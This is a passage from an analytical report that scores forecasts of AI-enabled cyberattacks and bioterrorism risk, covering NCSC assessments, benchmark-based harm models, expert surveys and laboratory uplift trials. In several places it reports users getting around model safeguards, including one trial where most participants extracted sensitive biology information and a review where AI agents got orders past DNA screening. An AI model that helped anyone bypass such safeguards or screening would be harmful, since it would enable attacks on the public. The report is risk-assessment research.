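| More advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | 25–35% | End of 2024 | Microsoft, OpenAI and Google reported no new kinds of attack | Did not happen, as expected |
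| Sophisticated uses are highly likely to stay with attackers who have good training data, expertise and resources | 80–90% | January 2026 | The 2025 extortionist used a commercial model | Wrong about data; unclear about expertise |
| Criminals' use of AI will likely add to the ransomware threat | 55–75% | January 2026 | AI-written ransomware on sale in 2025 | Came true |
| Capable groups will almost certainly sell AI-enabled hacking tools | 95% or more | 2025 and beyond | The same sales, by someone less capable than the analysts had in mind | Came true |
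| There is a realistic possibility that highly capable states hold enough malware to train a model | 40% to just under 50% | January 2024 | Secret | Cannot tell |

The assessment did well overall, but some of its forecasts were easy to get right. The NCSC stated in January 2024 that every type of attacker was already using AI, so an increase over the next two years was almost certain. The agency was also partly judging its own forecast when it wrote in December 2024 that criminals were using AI to raise the volume and impact of attacks (NCSC, 2024). A forecast of how many more attacks there would be, or how much more they would cost, would have been far more useful to someone setting a security budget.

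The judgement on advanced uses was more informative, since many people in early 2024 feared that such attacks were imminent. It was correct by some margin, as the Chinese campaign came to light nine months after the end of 2024, but the campaign still fell within the assessment's two-year period. A reader who took "unlikely before 2025" to mean "unlikely until the next assessment" would have been badly prepared for it.

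### Scoring the 2025 assessment

The second assessment focused more on software flaws and the spread of tools. The NCSC dated most of its judgements "to 2027" or "by 2027", so the verdicts below are provisional.

| Judgement in May 2025 | Yardstick range | Horizon | Evidence by December 2026 | Verdict so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly make intrusions more effective, raising the frequency and intensity of threats | 95% or more | To 2027 | Marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026 | Coming true |
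| Growth will highly likely come from existing techniques and not from new kinds of threat | 80–90% | To 2027 | Stolen credentials and unpatched devices in the September 2026 cases | Coming true |
| AI will almost certainly shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation | 95% or more | By 2027 | Indirect only | Cannot tell |
| The most significant development will highly likely be AI that helps find and exploit flaws | 80–90% | To 2027 | Record numbers of fixes, but few confirmed new exploits | Partly |
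| AI will highly likely improve the discovery of zero-days by skilled attackers who can adapt or build models | 80–90% | To 2027 | Possible zero-days found by a group that included students | Probably true, and for a wider group |
| AI-enabled tools will highly likely reach more states and other attackers | 80–90% | To 2027 | Criminals and state-sponsored groups share the same tools | Came true |
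| Attackers will almost certainly exploit AI systems connected to other technology | 95% or more | To 2027 | Access keys stolen through an AI vendor's test system | Came true |
| Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks are unlikely | 25–35% | To 2027 | People still directed the main reported campaigns | Open |

By May 2025, attackers were already exploiting newly disclosed flaws within days, and the analysts were almost certain that AI would shorten this delay further. Testing that forecast would require measuring the typical delay for a large set of flaws in the same way before and after it was made. The breaches that took two or three hours are not evidence for it, because that figure is the length of an attack, not the time since the flaw was disclosed.

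Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026 alone. In early November, experts had not seen a matching rise in exploitation, yet three weeks later the NCSC announced a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both observations can be correct, because some hackers may be using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, and they can get in with a forgotten access key even if the software has no flaw.

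The NCSC judged that flaw-finding would be the most significant development, but Anthropic disagrees with that emphasis. It accepts that AI could produce exploits on a large scale, but argues that the risk is "more pronounced" across the attack as a whole, where AI lets hackers work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. The attacks reported so far support Anthropic's view. The NCSC was more clearly right about defenders, who are finding and repairing flaws at a record rate. Its judgement could still prove right for attackers too, because a secret stock of new exploits would not appear in either source until somebody used it.

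The forecast of wider access has the best support. The analysts expected criminals to get around the safeguards on public models and to adapt commercial security testing tools, then sell the result as a service. Martin reports that in November 2026 the NCSC described repurposed testing tools that ran on cheap open-weight models or on access bought from illegal resellers. Open-weight models have also quickly narrowed the gap with the frontier. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that one such model trailed the frontier in hacking ability by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. By July 2026 Lawfare, a national security publication, called these models "extremely useful" for organising attacks.

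The same assessment overstated how likely the greatest benefits were to stay with states. It stated that "in the near-term" only highly capable states, with money, expertise and good training data, could harness AI's full potential in advanced operations. "Full potential" is too vague to score, but a group that included undergraduates used a commercial model to look for zero-days, the sort of work that the analysts had associated with people able to fine-tune or build their own systems.

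### Can attacks run without people?

The analysts judged that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely up to 2027, which is the most important of the judgements still open. They added that skilled people would have to stay involved and would experiment with automating parts of an attack.

Whether the forecast has failed depends partly on what the NCSC meant when it called the "development" of such attacks unlikely. The word could mean building a system that can carry them out or actually carrying one out. A test could settle the question only under the first meaning. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that models with safeguards off broke into a simulated company network with no planted way in. The second meaning is more natural in a threat assessment, and under that meaning the forecast has not failed.

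An intrusion into a real, competently defended organisation would refute the forecast if a person chose the target and the aim, and AI then carried out the attack without further human help. To rule out such help, investigators would need records from the attackers' system, ideally checked by someone other than the company that supplied the model. They would also have to decide what "advanced" means, because the assessment does not define it. An AI agent that logs in with a stolen password and copies some files may need no human help, but few specialists would call that attack advanced.

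The Chinese campaign of 2025 falls short of full automation because people made decisions along the way. The later theft of login tokens comes closer, but AI agents did "nearly all" of the work, and only for part of the attack. If investigators keep finding human decisions in the most capable campaigns until the deadline, that will support the NCSC's forecast. A lack of reports would be much weaker evidence, because victims can rarely tell whether a person or a program sent a command, and a state with a fully automated system would have good reason to hide it.

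If the period closes when 2027 begins, only weeks remain and the judgement will probably hold. If it runs to the end of 2027, a probability of 25–35% now looks too low, given how much of the work attackers have already automated and how quickly open-weight models are improving.

### The NCSC's view at the end of 2026

In November, before its second set of forecasts had expired, the agency replaced them with a third assessment, the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which looks ahead to 2028. According to Martin, the agency's annual review, released the same month, called it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware would feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. This forecast specifies an event, a kind of victim and a date, so it should be easier to score than most of the earlier judgements, if investigators can establish what the malware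 used AI for.

NCSC officials differ in emphasis on whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. In its annual review, the agency expects defenders to keep the "structural advantage" because they own the systems and can change them. Dave Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, warned in September that attackers could use AI more freely because automated defences could not yet be relied on. Both views could be right if attackers benefit first, and the government is spending on the assumption that defenders can catch up. One project used AI to search live government systems for weaknesses and found hundreds of potential problems, some critical.

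On 1 December Peter Haigh set out the NCSC's latest position in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which responded to AISI's test. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the main points. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", but cautioned that it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fell short of the government's security standards. Defenders could probably detect such attacks, but would still need to respond in time.

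"Possible – perhaps likely" is looser than the language of the formal assessments. The yardstick does not include "possible", and the NCSC gave no proportion of networks. It was clearer about timing, and expected open-weight models to reach comparable ability during 2027. It advised organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to install security updates on the rest within hours instead of days. It also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier, which includes both of its own earlier assessments, was now likely to be out of date.

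## A model that turns test scores into expected cyber harm

The NCSC's assessments did not quantify the harm that AI would add to cyberattacks. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate it in dollars. They built nine risk models, each estimating the yearly harm from one kind of attack when the attackers have AI of a given ability. They used scores on hacking tests as a proxy for that ability, so the estimates can also cover AI systems that nobody has built yet.

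### From attackers to dollars

All nine risk models use the same formula:

expected yearly harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × harm per success

In symbols, *R* = *N* × *A* × *p* × *H*. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 4 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $2 million. That makes 200 attempts, 10 successes and $20 million of expected harm. AI then attracts ten more groups, speeds up their work and makes them somewhat better at it:

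| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker | 4 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $2 million | 1 |
| Expected yearly harm | $20 million | $57.6 million | 2.88 |

No single factor doubled, but the harm nearly tripled because the ratios multiply.

The chance that an attack succeeds is itself a product of the chances of success at each stage. The modellers split each attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods and aims, and kept the stages where failure would end the attack. In one risk model, which covers ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, the estimated chances of success without AI at six stages are 60%, 50%, 70%, 65%, 80% and about 30%, the last being the chance that the victim pays. An attacker who had to get through all six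 would succeed about 3% of the time. If AI raised each chance by a tenth of its value, the combined chance would rise by 77%.

To build a risk model, the team chose a type of attacker, a target and a method. They used police, government and industry data to estimate each factor in the expected harm for attacks made without AI, and a cybersecurity expert checked the figures. They then asked experts how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of an AI system that could solve a particular test problem. A computer drew a value for each factor from the range an expert thought plausible, multiplied the values together and repeated this many times, which produced a spread of possible harms instead of a single figure.

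The test problems came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported for rewards. The modellers looked at two levels of ability. The first was that of the best AI of late 2025, which solved 55% of the Cybench puzzles it attempted and 12.5% of the BountyBench tasks. The second was that of a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every problem in both benchmarks.

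### Nine experts, fifty estimates each

The modellers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to a Delphi study, and nine accepted. They worked on only one scenario, the ransomware attack on smaller businesses. Each expert had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability, for a total of 50 estimates. For each one they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay in between, and their reasons. Superforecasters then led an online discussion, and the experts revised their answers.

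Much of the discussion was about obstacles that AI might not remove. Some experts thought the hardest part of joining the ransomware trade was gaining criminals' trust, since the gang LockBit had asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. AI could allow more attacks by taking over the slowest technical work, but more attacks might also attract the police. The experts were especially unsure whether an AI system that was good at hacking would be any good at negotiating a ransom.

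The experts agreed much more closely about probabilities than about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, and their disagreement over quantities grew as the test problems got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while a dollar figure has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI estimate, apparently without considering that estimate, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI. Odd answers like these matter because each expert's answers carry a ninth of the weight in the final result.

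### Language models as stand-ins for experts

The nine risk models needed thousands of estimates, far more than the panel could supply. For the other eight scenarios, the team used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five invented specialists, including a malware analyst and a network defender. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In the ransomware scenario, where simulated and human experts could be compared directly, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the estimates together in the formula compounded these gaps, so the increase in total harm that the human experts expected could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. The simulated experts also sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI system, which makes little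 sense because that system can also solve every easier problem.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), which shares an author with the cyber study, supports this approach, arguing that language models have learned from academic papers and threat reports and are cheap enough to use for many more risk assessments than human panels could handle. But *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) warns that the method is circular, because it uses AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems. It also notes that close agreement with human experts would not prove the estimates accurate, since the experts may be wrong. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 experts, and several of the cyber modellers helped to write it.

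### What the nine risk models found

The scenarios range from invoice-payment fraud by an amateur to theft of missile designs by a leading state's hackers. In seven of the nine, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm, and AI that could solve every test problem increased it further. Late-2025 AI increased expected harm most in the amateur's phishing scheme. But the team included only scenarios where they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven-of-nine result is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole.

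In its 2024 assessment, the NCSC expected less-skilled attackers to gain the most at several stages of an attack, but the nine risk models show no consistent advantage for either skilled or unskilled attackers. None of the four factors consistently contributed the most across the scenarios, and attempts per attacker never did. The reason given by the simulated experts was that criminals who attack more often run a greater risk of arrest and need more infrastructure. The modellers calculated each factor's share of the increase by comparing the logarithms of the ratios. In the invented example above, the better chance of success accounts for 44% of the increase, the extra attempts for 38% and the extra attackers for 17%.

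In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, late-2025 AI appeared to reduce the expected harm. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might mislead skilled hackers or slow them down. That is possible, but the modellers found that part of the drop came from the ranges around the experts' best guesses. For quantities, they calculated the average as (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* is the lowest value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the most likely harm per attack without AI is $2 million, with a range of $1 million to $21 million. The average is then $5 million. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess of $2 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $3 million, the average falls to $2 million.

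Murray and colleagues describe their results as illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Outside the ransomware scenario, the results are carefully calculated, but essentially from one language model's opinions.

### How well the method holds up

The two benchmarks are a weak basis for estimating harm. Neither measures the ability to deceive people, yet the largest increase was for phishing, which depends on deception. Converting a score into a level of ability also took some guesswork. OpenAI's o3 solved five BountyBench tasks, which the team had ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty. The team treated this as equivalent to solving the 14 easiest.

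Jackson and colleagues report that benchmarks also have a growing problem with saturation, where leading AI systems solve nearly every task and their scores no longer distinguish them. Once an AI system reaches the top of the scale, the estimated harm stops rising, even if later systems are more capable. The systems that broke into AISI's simulated company network in 2026 had an ability that neither benchmark was designed to measure. The modellers say that relying on two benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach, and they are working on adding incident data and cyber ranges (simulated computer networks on which researchers can test attacks safely).

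The calculation also treats the factors as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably good at hiding it too. Suppose that in the invented example, attempts per attacker could be 4 or 8, and the chance of success 5% or 11%, with each value equally likely. The averages are still 6 attempts and 8%. If the two factors are independent, the expected harm stays at $57.6 million, with a one-in-four chance of the worst outcome, $105.6 million. If they are always both low or both high, the expected harm rises to $64.8 million, and the chance of the worst outcome to one in two.

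The modellers capture some of this connection, because the factors depend on the AI's test scores and each run of the calculation takes all its values from a single expert. To capture the rest, they would also have to ask experts to estimate how each pair of factors is related. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and poor estimates could make the model worse.

A critic raised a more basic objection in the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the modellers' post on the forum LessWrong. The risk models leave out how criminals and victims would react to each other. If attacks became very profitable, criminals would launch many more of them, and victims losing too much money would improve their defences. The modellers agreed that this was probably the biggest drawback for now. They had left out new defences because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. They had also assumed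 that attackers could get around an AI system's safeguards, though the formula could include the chance of doing so as a fifth factor.

The critic suspected that asking experts for the total damage would be more accurate, since they could take all of this into account. The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people asked for a total may be picturing different attacks. They also cited older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. The critic answered that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, the calculation leaves out their disagreement. Nobody has yet compared the two approaches for AI cyber risk. The critic's point about accuracy seems strong, but a company can't tell from a single total which stage of an attack to defend.

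The hardest problem is the lack of observed losses to check the estimates against. Attackers rarely publicise their failures, and many victims keep quiet. The FBI's count of AI-related losses does not separate amateurs from skilled gangs or small victims from large ones, so researchers cannot use it to test any one scenario. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can validate a model of catastrophic risk without observing the outcomes it is meant to help prevent. They suggest testing parts of the model, for example by comparing the results of a trial of novice hackers using AI with the estimate for the same task.

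The modellers defend publishing uncertain numbers by citing a 1975 study that estimated the probability of reactor accidents for the American nuclear regulator. The study drew heavy criticism, and the regulator partly rejected it in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the danger than the large failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. The comparison supports publishing assumptions so that others can criticize them, but it offers less support for the model's totals, because engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail far more completely than anyone can list the uses of AI.

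### The MIT survey of 24 risks

In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts directly estimated in late 2025 how likely each of 24 AI risks was to cause harm at each of five levels of severity by late 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy.

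The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. With practical, cost-effective countermeasures, five risks remained above 10%, including a category that combines cyberattacks with weapons development.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because the financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Five years of internet crime losses at the level Americans reported in 2025 would exceed $100 billion, although the FBI linked only a small share of those losses to AI. The risks also overlap, since an AI-assisted attack with a biological weapon could count under several headings. Eighteen risks of 10% each would imply an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe only if they were independent.

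The study describes its percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies, and uses 10% only as a reference point. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web summary of the same survey, says that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable. Those frameworks are poorly suited to estimates that could cross 10% with a small change in the scale's wording. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) notes that such probabilities are often experts' best guesses and recommends that analysts also express uncertainty in other ways.

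The survey is more useful for comparing very different risks, such as fraud, disinformation and attacks on AI systems, and for deciding which deserve attention first. A hospital can't use it to decide whether to spend its money on keeping intruders out or on recovering faster. A risk model can help with that choice even if its dollar figures are wrong, provided that it ranks the defences correctly. Neither is a sound basis for declaring an AI system safe to release, which would require an upper limit on the harm. The survey reports average beliefs, and Jackson and colleagues warn that risk models covering only some of the possible attacks may give a lower limit.

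## The 2025 study of AI and biological risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025) links the probability of one kind of catastrophe to specific AI capabilities, which the experts in the MIT survey did not do. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI reached each of 13 capabilities, and if companies and governments took certain precautions.

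Many of the experts came from leading laboratories, biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. People who work on a danger may be inclined to rate it highly, but the superforecasters answered much as the experts did. The median expert's answers were:

| Scenario | Annual risk of the epidemic |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
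| AI enables half of non-experts to make a live virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25% scenario, although it is easily mistaken for a reduction from the 1.5%, which appears close to it in the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. In the 1.25% scenario, the precautions remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about nine-tenths. These precautions are demanding. Developers would have to keep the weights of frontier models private and stop users from getting around the safeguards, and the major economies would have to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their customers and orders.

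The order of the two higher figures is odd. The experts gave the written-test scenario a higher figure than the one in which half of non-experts could make a live virus, though the latter is much closer to an epidemic. The difference of a quarter of a percentage point probably means little, since 46 people were making rough guesses about a rare event, but it does suggest that they weren't ranking the scenarios by how near each came to harm.

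GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches similar numbers by a different method, using historical cases and a simple model. It considers only attackers acting alone. If AI enabled a further 10% of science graduates to make a fairly complex virus, and also helped them plan an attack, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. GovAI converts this increase into 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic.

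### What the 1.5% claims

Forecasters who make a conditional forecast are not predicting that the condition will be met, or claiming that meeting it would cause the harm. A model that passes a virology test is probably good at a lot of other biology, and the forecasters may have been reacting to that broader ability rather than to the test result itself.

For a single forecaster, though, the conditional and unconditional numbers have to fit together:

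P(epidemic) = P(pass) × P(epidemic, given a pass) + P(no pass) × P(epidemic, given no pass)

The institute's question placed the pass in the first quarter of 2026. Someone who put the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% given a pass can't have thought a pass by then more than 20% likely, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%, which leaves no risk if there is no pass. If the same person put the risk without a pass at 0.2%, the implied chance of a pass is about 8%. Group medians needn't follow this rule, since each may come from a different person. But the figures are what we would expect from people who thought an early pass unlikely.

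When the pass happens, that forecaster should move to 1.5% unless something else has changed their mind. Nobody can yet say whether 1.5% is right, because the forecast is for 2028. Even then, a year without an epidemic would be almost as likely if the risk were 1.5% as if it were 0.3%.

### The test result that came five years early

The Virology Capabilities Test measures the ability to give practical help with experiments that have gone wrong. Participants forecast when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the test. Most thought this would happen after 2030, and they expected most of the other capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

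The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to measure what models could already do. OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025. The survey had run from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article carried by Wish Pittsburgh, so most of the forecasters thought this result was at least five years away when it was about two months away. Models had probably also reached a second capability, giving strong answers to long questions about creating biological threats. o3 also beat 94% of individual virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

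OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, as the survey was starting. The forecasters were therefore wrong about a publicly known model, although its virology score had not been made public.

This forecast was badly wrong, but only about dates. Taken literally, the experts' own estimates now imply an annual risk of 1.5%, five times their baseline. The question specified a pass in early 2026, so even experts who expected it in the 2030s were not being asked about the AI of the 2030s, with its many other abilities. Still, people may not picture a scenario very carefully if they find it implausible. A better way to judge the 1.5% is to ask whether a model that matches virologists' scores enables a novice to do a virologist's work.

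### From paper plans to company safeguards

The first controlled studies tested planning. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND reported on 36 people who had planned a biological attack on paper. Some used the internet and one of two language models, and others used only the internet. The quality of their plans did not differ significantly. Plans made with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only plans, and plans made with the other scored slightly higher. The participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help.

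OpenAI published its own study the same month, with 50 biologists at doctoral level and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. That December, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) rightly described the existing research as nascent and often speculative. Newer models also soon surpassed the ones that research had studied.

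In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards without waiting for proof that their models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials had shown notable uplift for novices on acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to the decision. OpenAI added similar safeguards to its ChatGPT agent in July, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

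These decisions are poor evidence that the models were dangerous, because the companies acted when they could not rule out danger. Earlier trials of this kind often had only eight to ten participants, far too few to rule out much. Anthropic has given two reasons for treating biology more cautiously than fraud or malware: a virus can spread far beyond its first victims, and laboratory supplies and equipment have become cheaper and easier to get.

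In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that tests had clearly shown its 2025 models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so the safeguards on those models mainly blocked help for novices trying to recreate known weapons. Anthropic can no longer give that assurance for its current models. It released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biological questions.

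### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 had technical backgrounds, and most of them did one long programming task, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants with AI could use several models, and everyone had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

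The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that both groups took, though the comparison somewhat favors the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes a question. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices were discarding good answers. Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information out of them.

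By mid-2025, AI models provided large uplift on on-screen tasks. If laboratory work depended mostly on knowing the right answer, the same models should have helped substantially in the lab too.

### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this between June and August 2025 and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The non-profit Active Site gave 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

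Participants received goals but no instructions. Three core tasks, done separately, modelled the main steps in making a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%), so one more success in the AI group would have nearly closed the gap.

These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore pooled the results from all the tasks, a calculation they had not planned, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have moderately reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

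Other measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached each of 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. An earlier laboratory comparison by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) also leaned towards a benefit, but it had only ten participants, so it adds little evidence.

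Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think less of it, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

The artificial setting made the work easier than a real attempt in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a stocked laboratory and never had to combine the steps into one project. But they could not ask another person for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks.

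### Did the forecasters change their minds?

They did, slightly. Active Site had asked the institute to collect predictions before the results came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
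|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters' predictions were the most accurate and the virologists' the least, though the groups were small. The virologists' main error was overestimating how easy the work is for beginners. The virologists' medians imply that AI would raise success by a third, which is near the trial's pooled estimate, while the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. So it isn't clear that the superforecasters understood AI's contribution better.

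The same people estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after seeing the trial's results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose predictions about the trial had been most accurate, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

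Parry and colleagues surveyed a new panel about a slightly wider event, so their figures are not a revision of the 2025 study's. The event also included laboratory accidents, so the estimates aren't purely forecasts of misuse. The survey took place after o3 had passed the virology test. The first panel's conditional forecast implied a risk of 1.5% at that point, but the new panel's median starting estimate was still 0.3%.

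The two panels' estimates of risk were much closer when the condition was practical skill. The second panel gave a median of 1.3% if half of the participants in a future trial completed the core tasks, and the first had given 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus. The conditions differ, but the similar estimates suggest that the weak point was the inference from AI's test performance to people's practical skill. Experts had underestimated how soon AI would pass the test, and the second panel then overestimated how much AI would help people in the lab. An official who acted on the 1.5% estimate alone would have relied on that inference, which the trial gives good reason to doubt, at least for the models of 2025.

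The panel did not expect much change soon. Its median forecast was that, if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Given how the first panel's dates turned out, there is some reason to doubt these forecasts.

### Hands-on skill or bad advice?

The trial is consistent with an old argument that written knowledge was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons. Biologists speak of tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Hong and colleagues suggest that some of it, such as recognising healthy cells by eye, may be easier to teach by demonstration than in a chat. They also point out that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. On this view, a model could score perfectly on every written test and most beginners using it could still be unable to do the lab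 work.

Those who worry more reply that beginners get stuck on troubleshooting, and that models can now do it. Seth Donoughe, who co-wrote the virology test, told TIME that the expertise to cause a pandemic "could become accessible to many, many more people."

Writing for SecureBio in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) object to treating tacit knowledge as one thing. Learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, while basic manual skills take weeks, and they argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only these basic skills. As evidence they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the thousands of students who enter a yearly biological engineering competition. Most of those students had teachers, which weakens the comparison with someone working alone. The trial itself provides a better example. Over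 half of the group without AI grew cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge.

The most useful new evidence is a reanalysis of the trial's records by SecureBio and RAND, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). It examines one core task that begins with a design decision people can make entirely at a computer. Of the 60 AI users who got as far as requesting materials, only 29 had a design that could have worked. The original count showed that 56 had requested the right materials, but the laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had also ordered wrong ones and then used those. Twelve people finished the task, which is 41% of the 29 with a workable design but only 21% of the 56 in the original count. The lower figure had suggested that poor laboratory skills were the obstacle.

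Mid-2025 models often gave bad advice at this step, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better. If all 60 people had started from a workable design and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who got the design right may also have been more careful. This was also only one of the three core tasks. Even so, a good part of what looked like a lack of hands-on skill was a lack of correct answers, which models have quickly been getting better at giving.

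The trials make it unlikely that the AI of mid-2025 at least tripled a typical novice's chance of success at a laboratory task. They don't rule out a smaller effect, and their results may not hold for the models of late 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, describes AI agents outperforming the median expert on some design and automation tasks, including getting orders past DNA screening. If that result holds outside a test, the 0.4% forecast is too optimistic, because it relied on screening.

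The trials also provide almost no evidence about trained scientists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the manual skill. In tests for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, doctoral-level biologists scored 0.64 out of 1 on planning tasks with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, although assessors judged none of the plans fully workable. Nobody seems to have run a laboratory trial with experts. Such a trial would be harder to run and justify, but experts are the people better models are most likely to make dangerous first.

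### The biological cases of 2026

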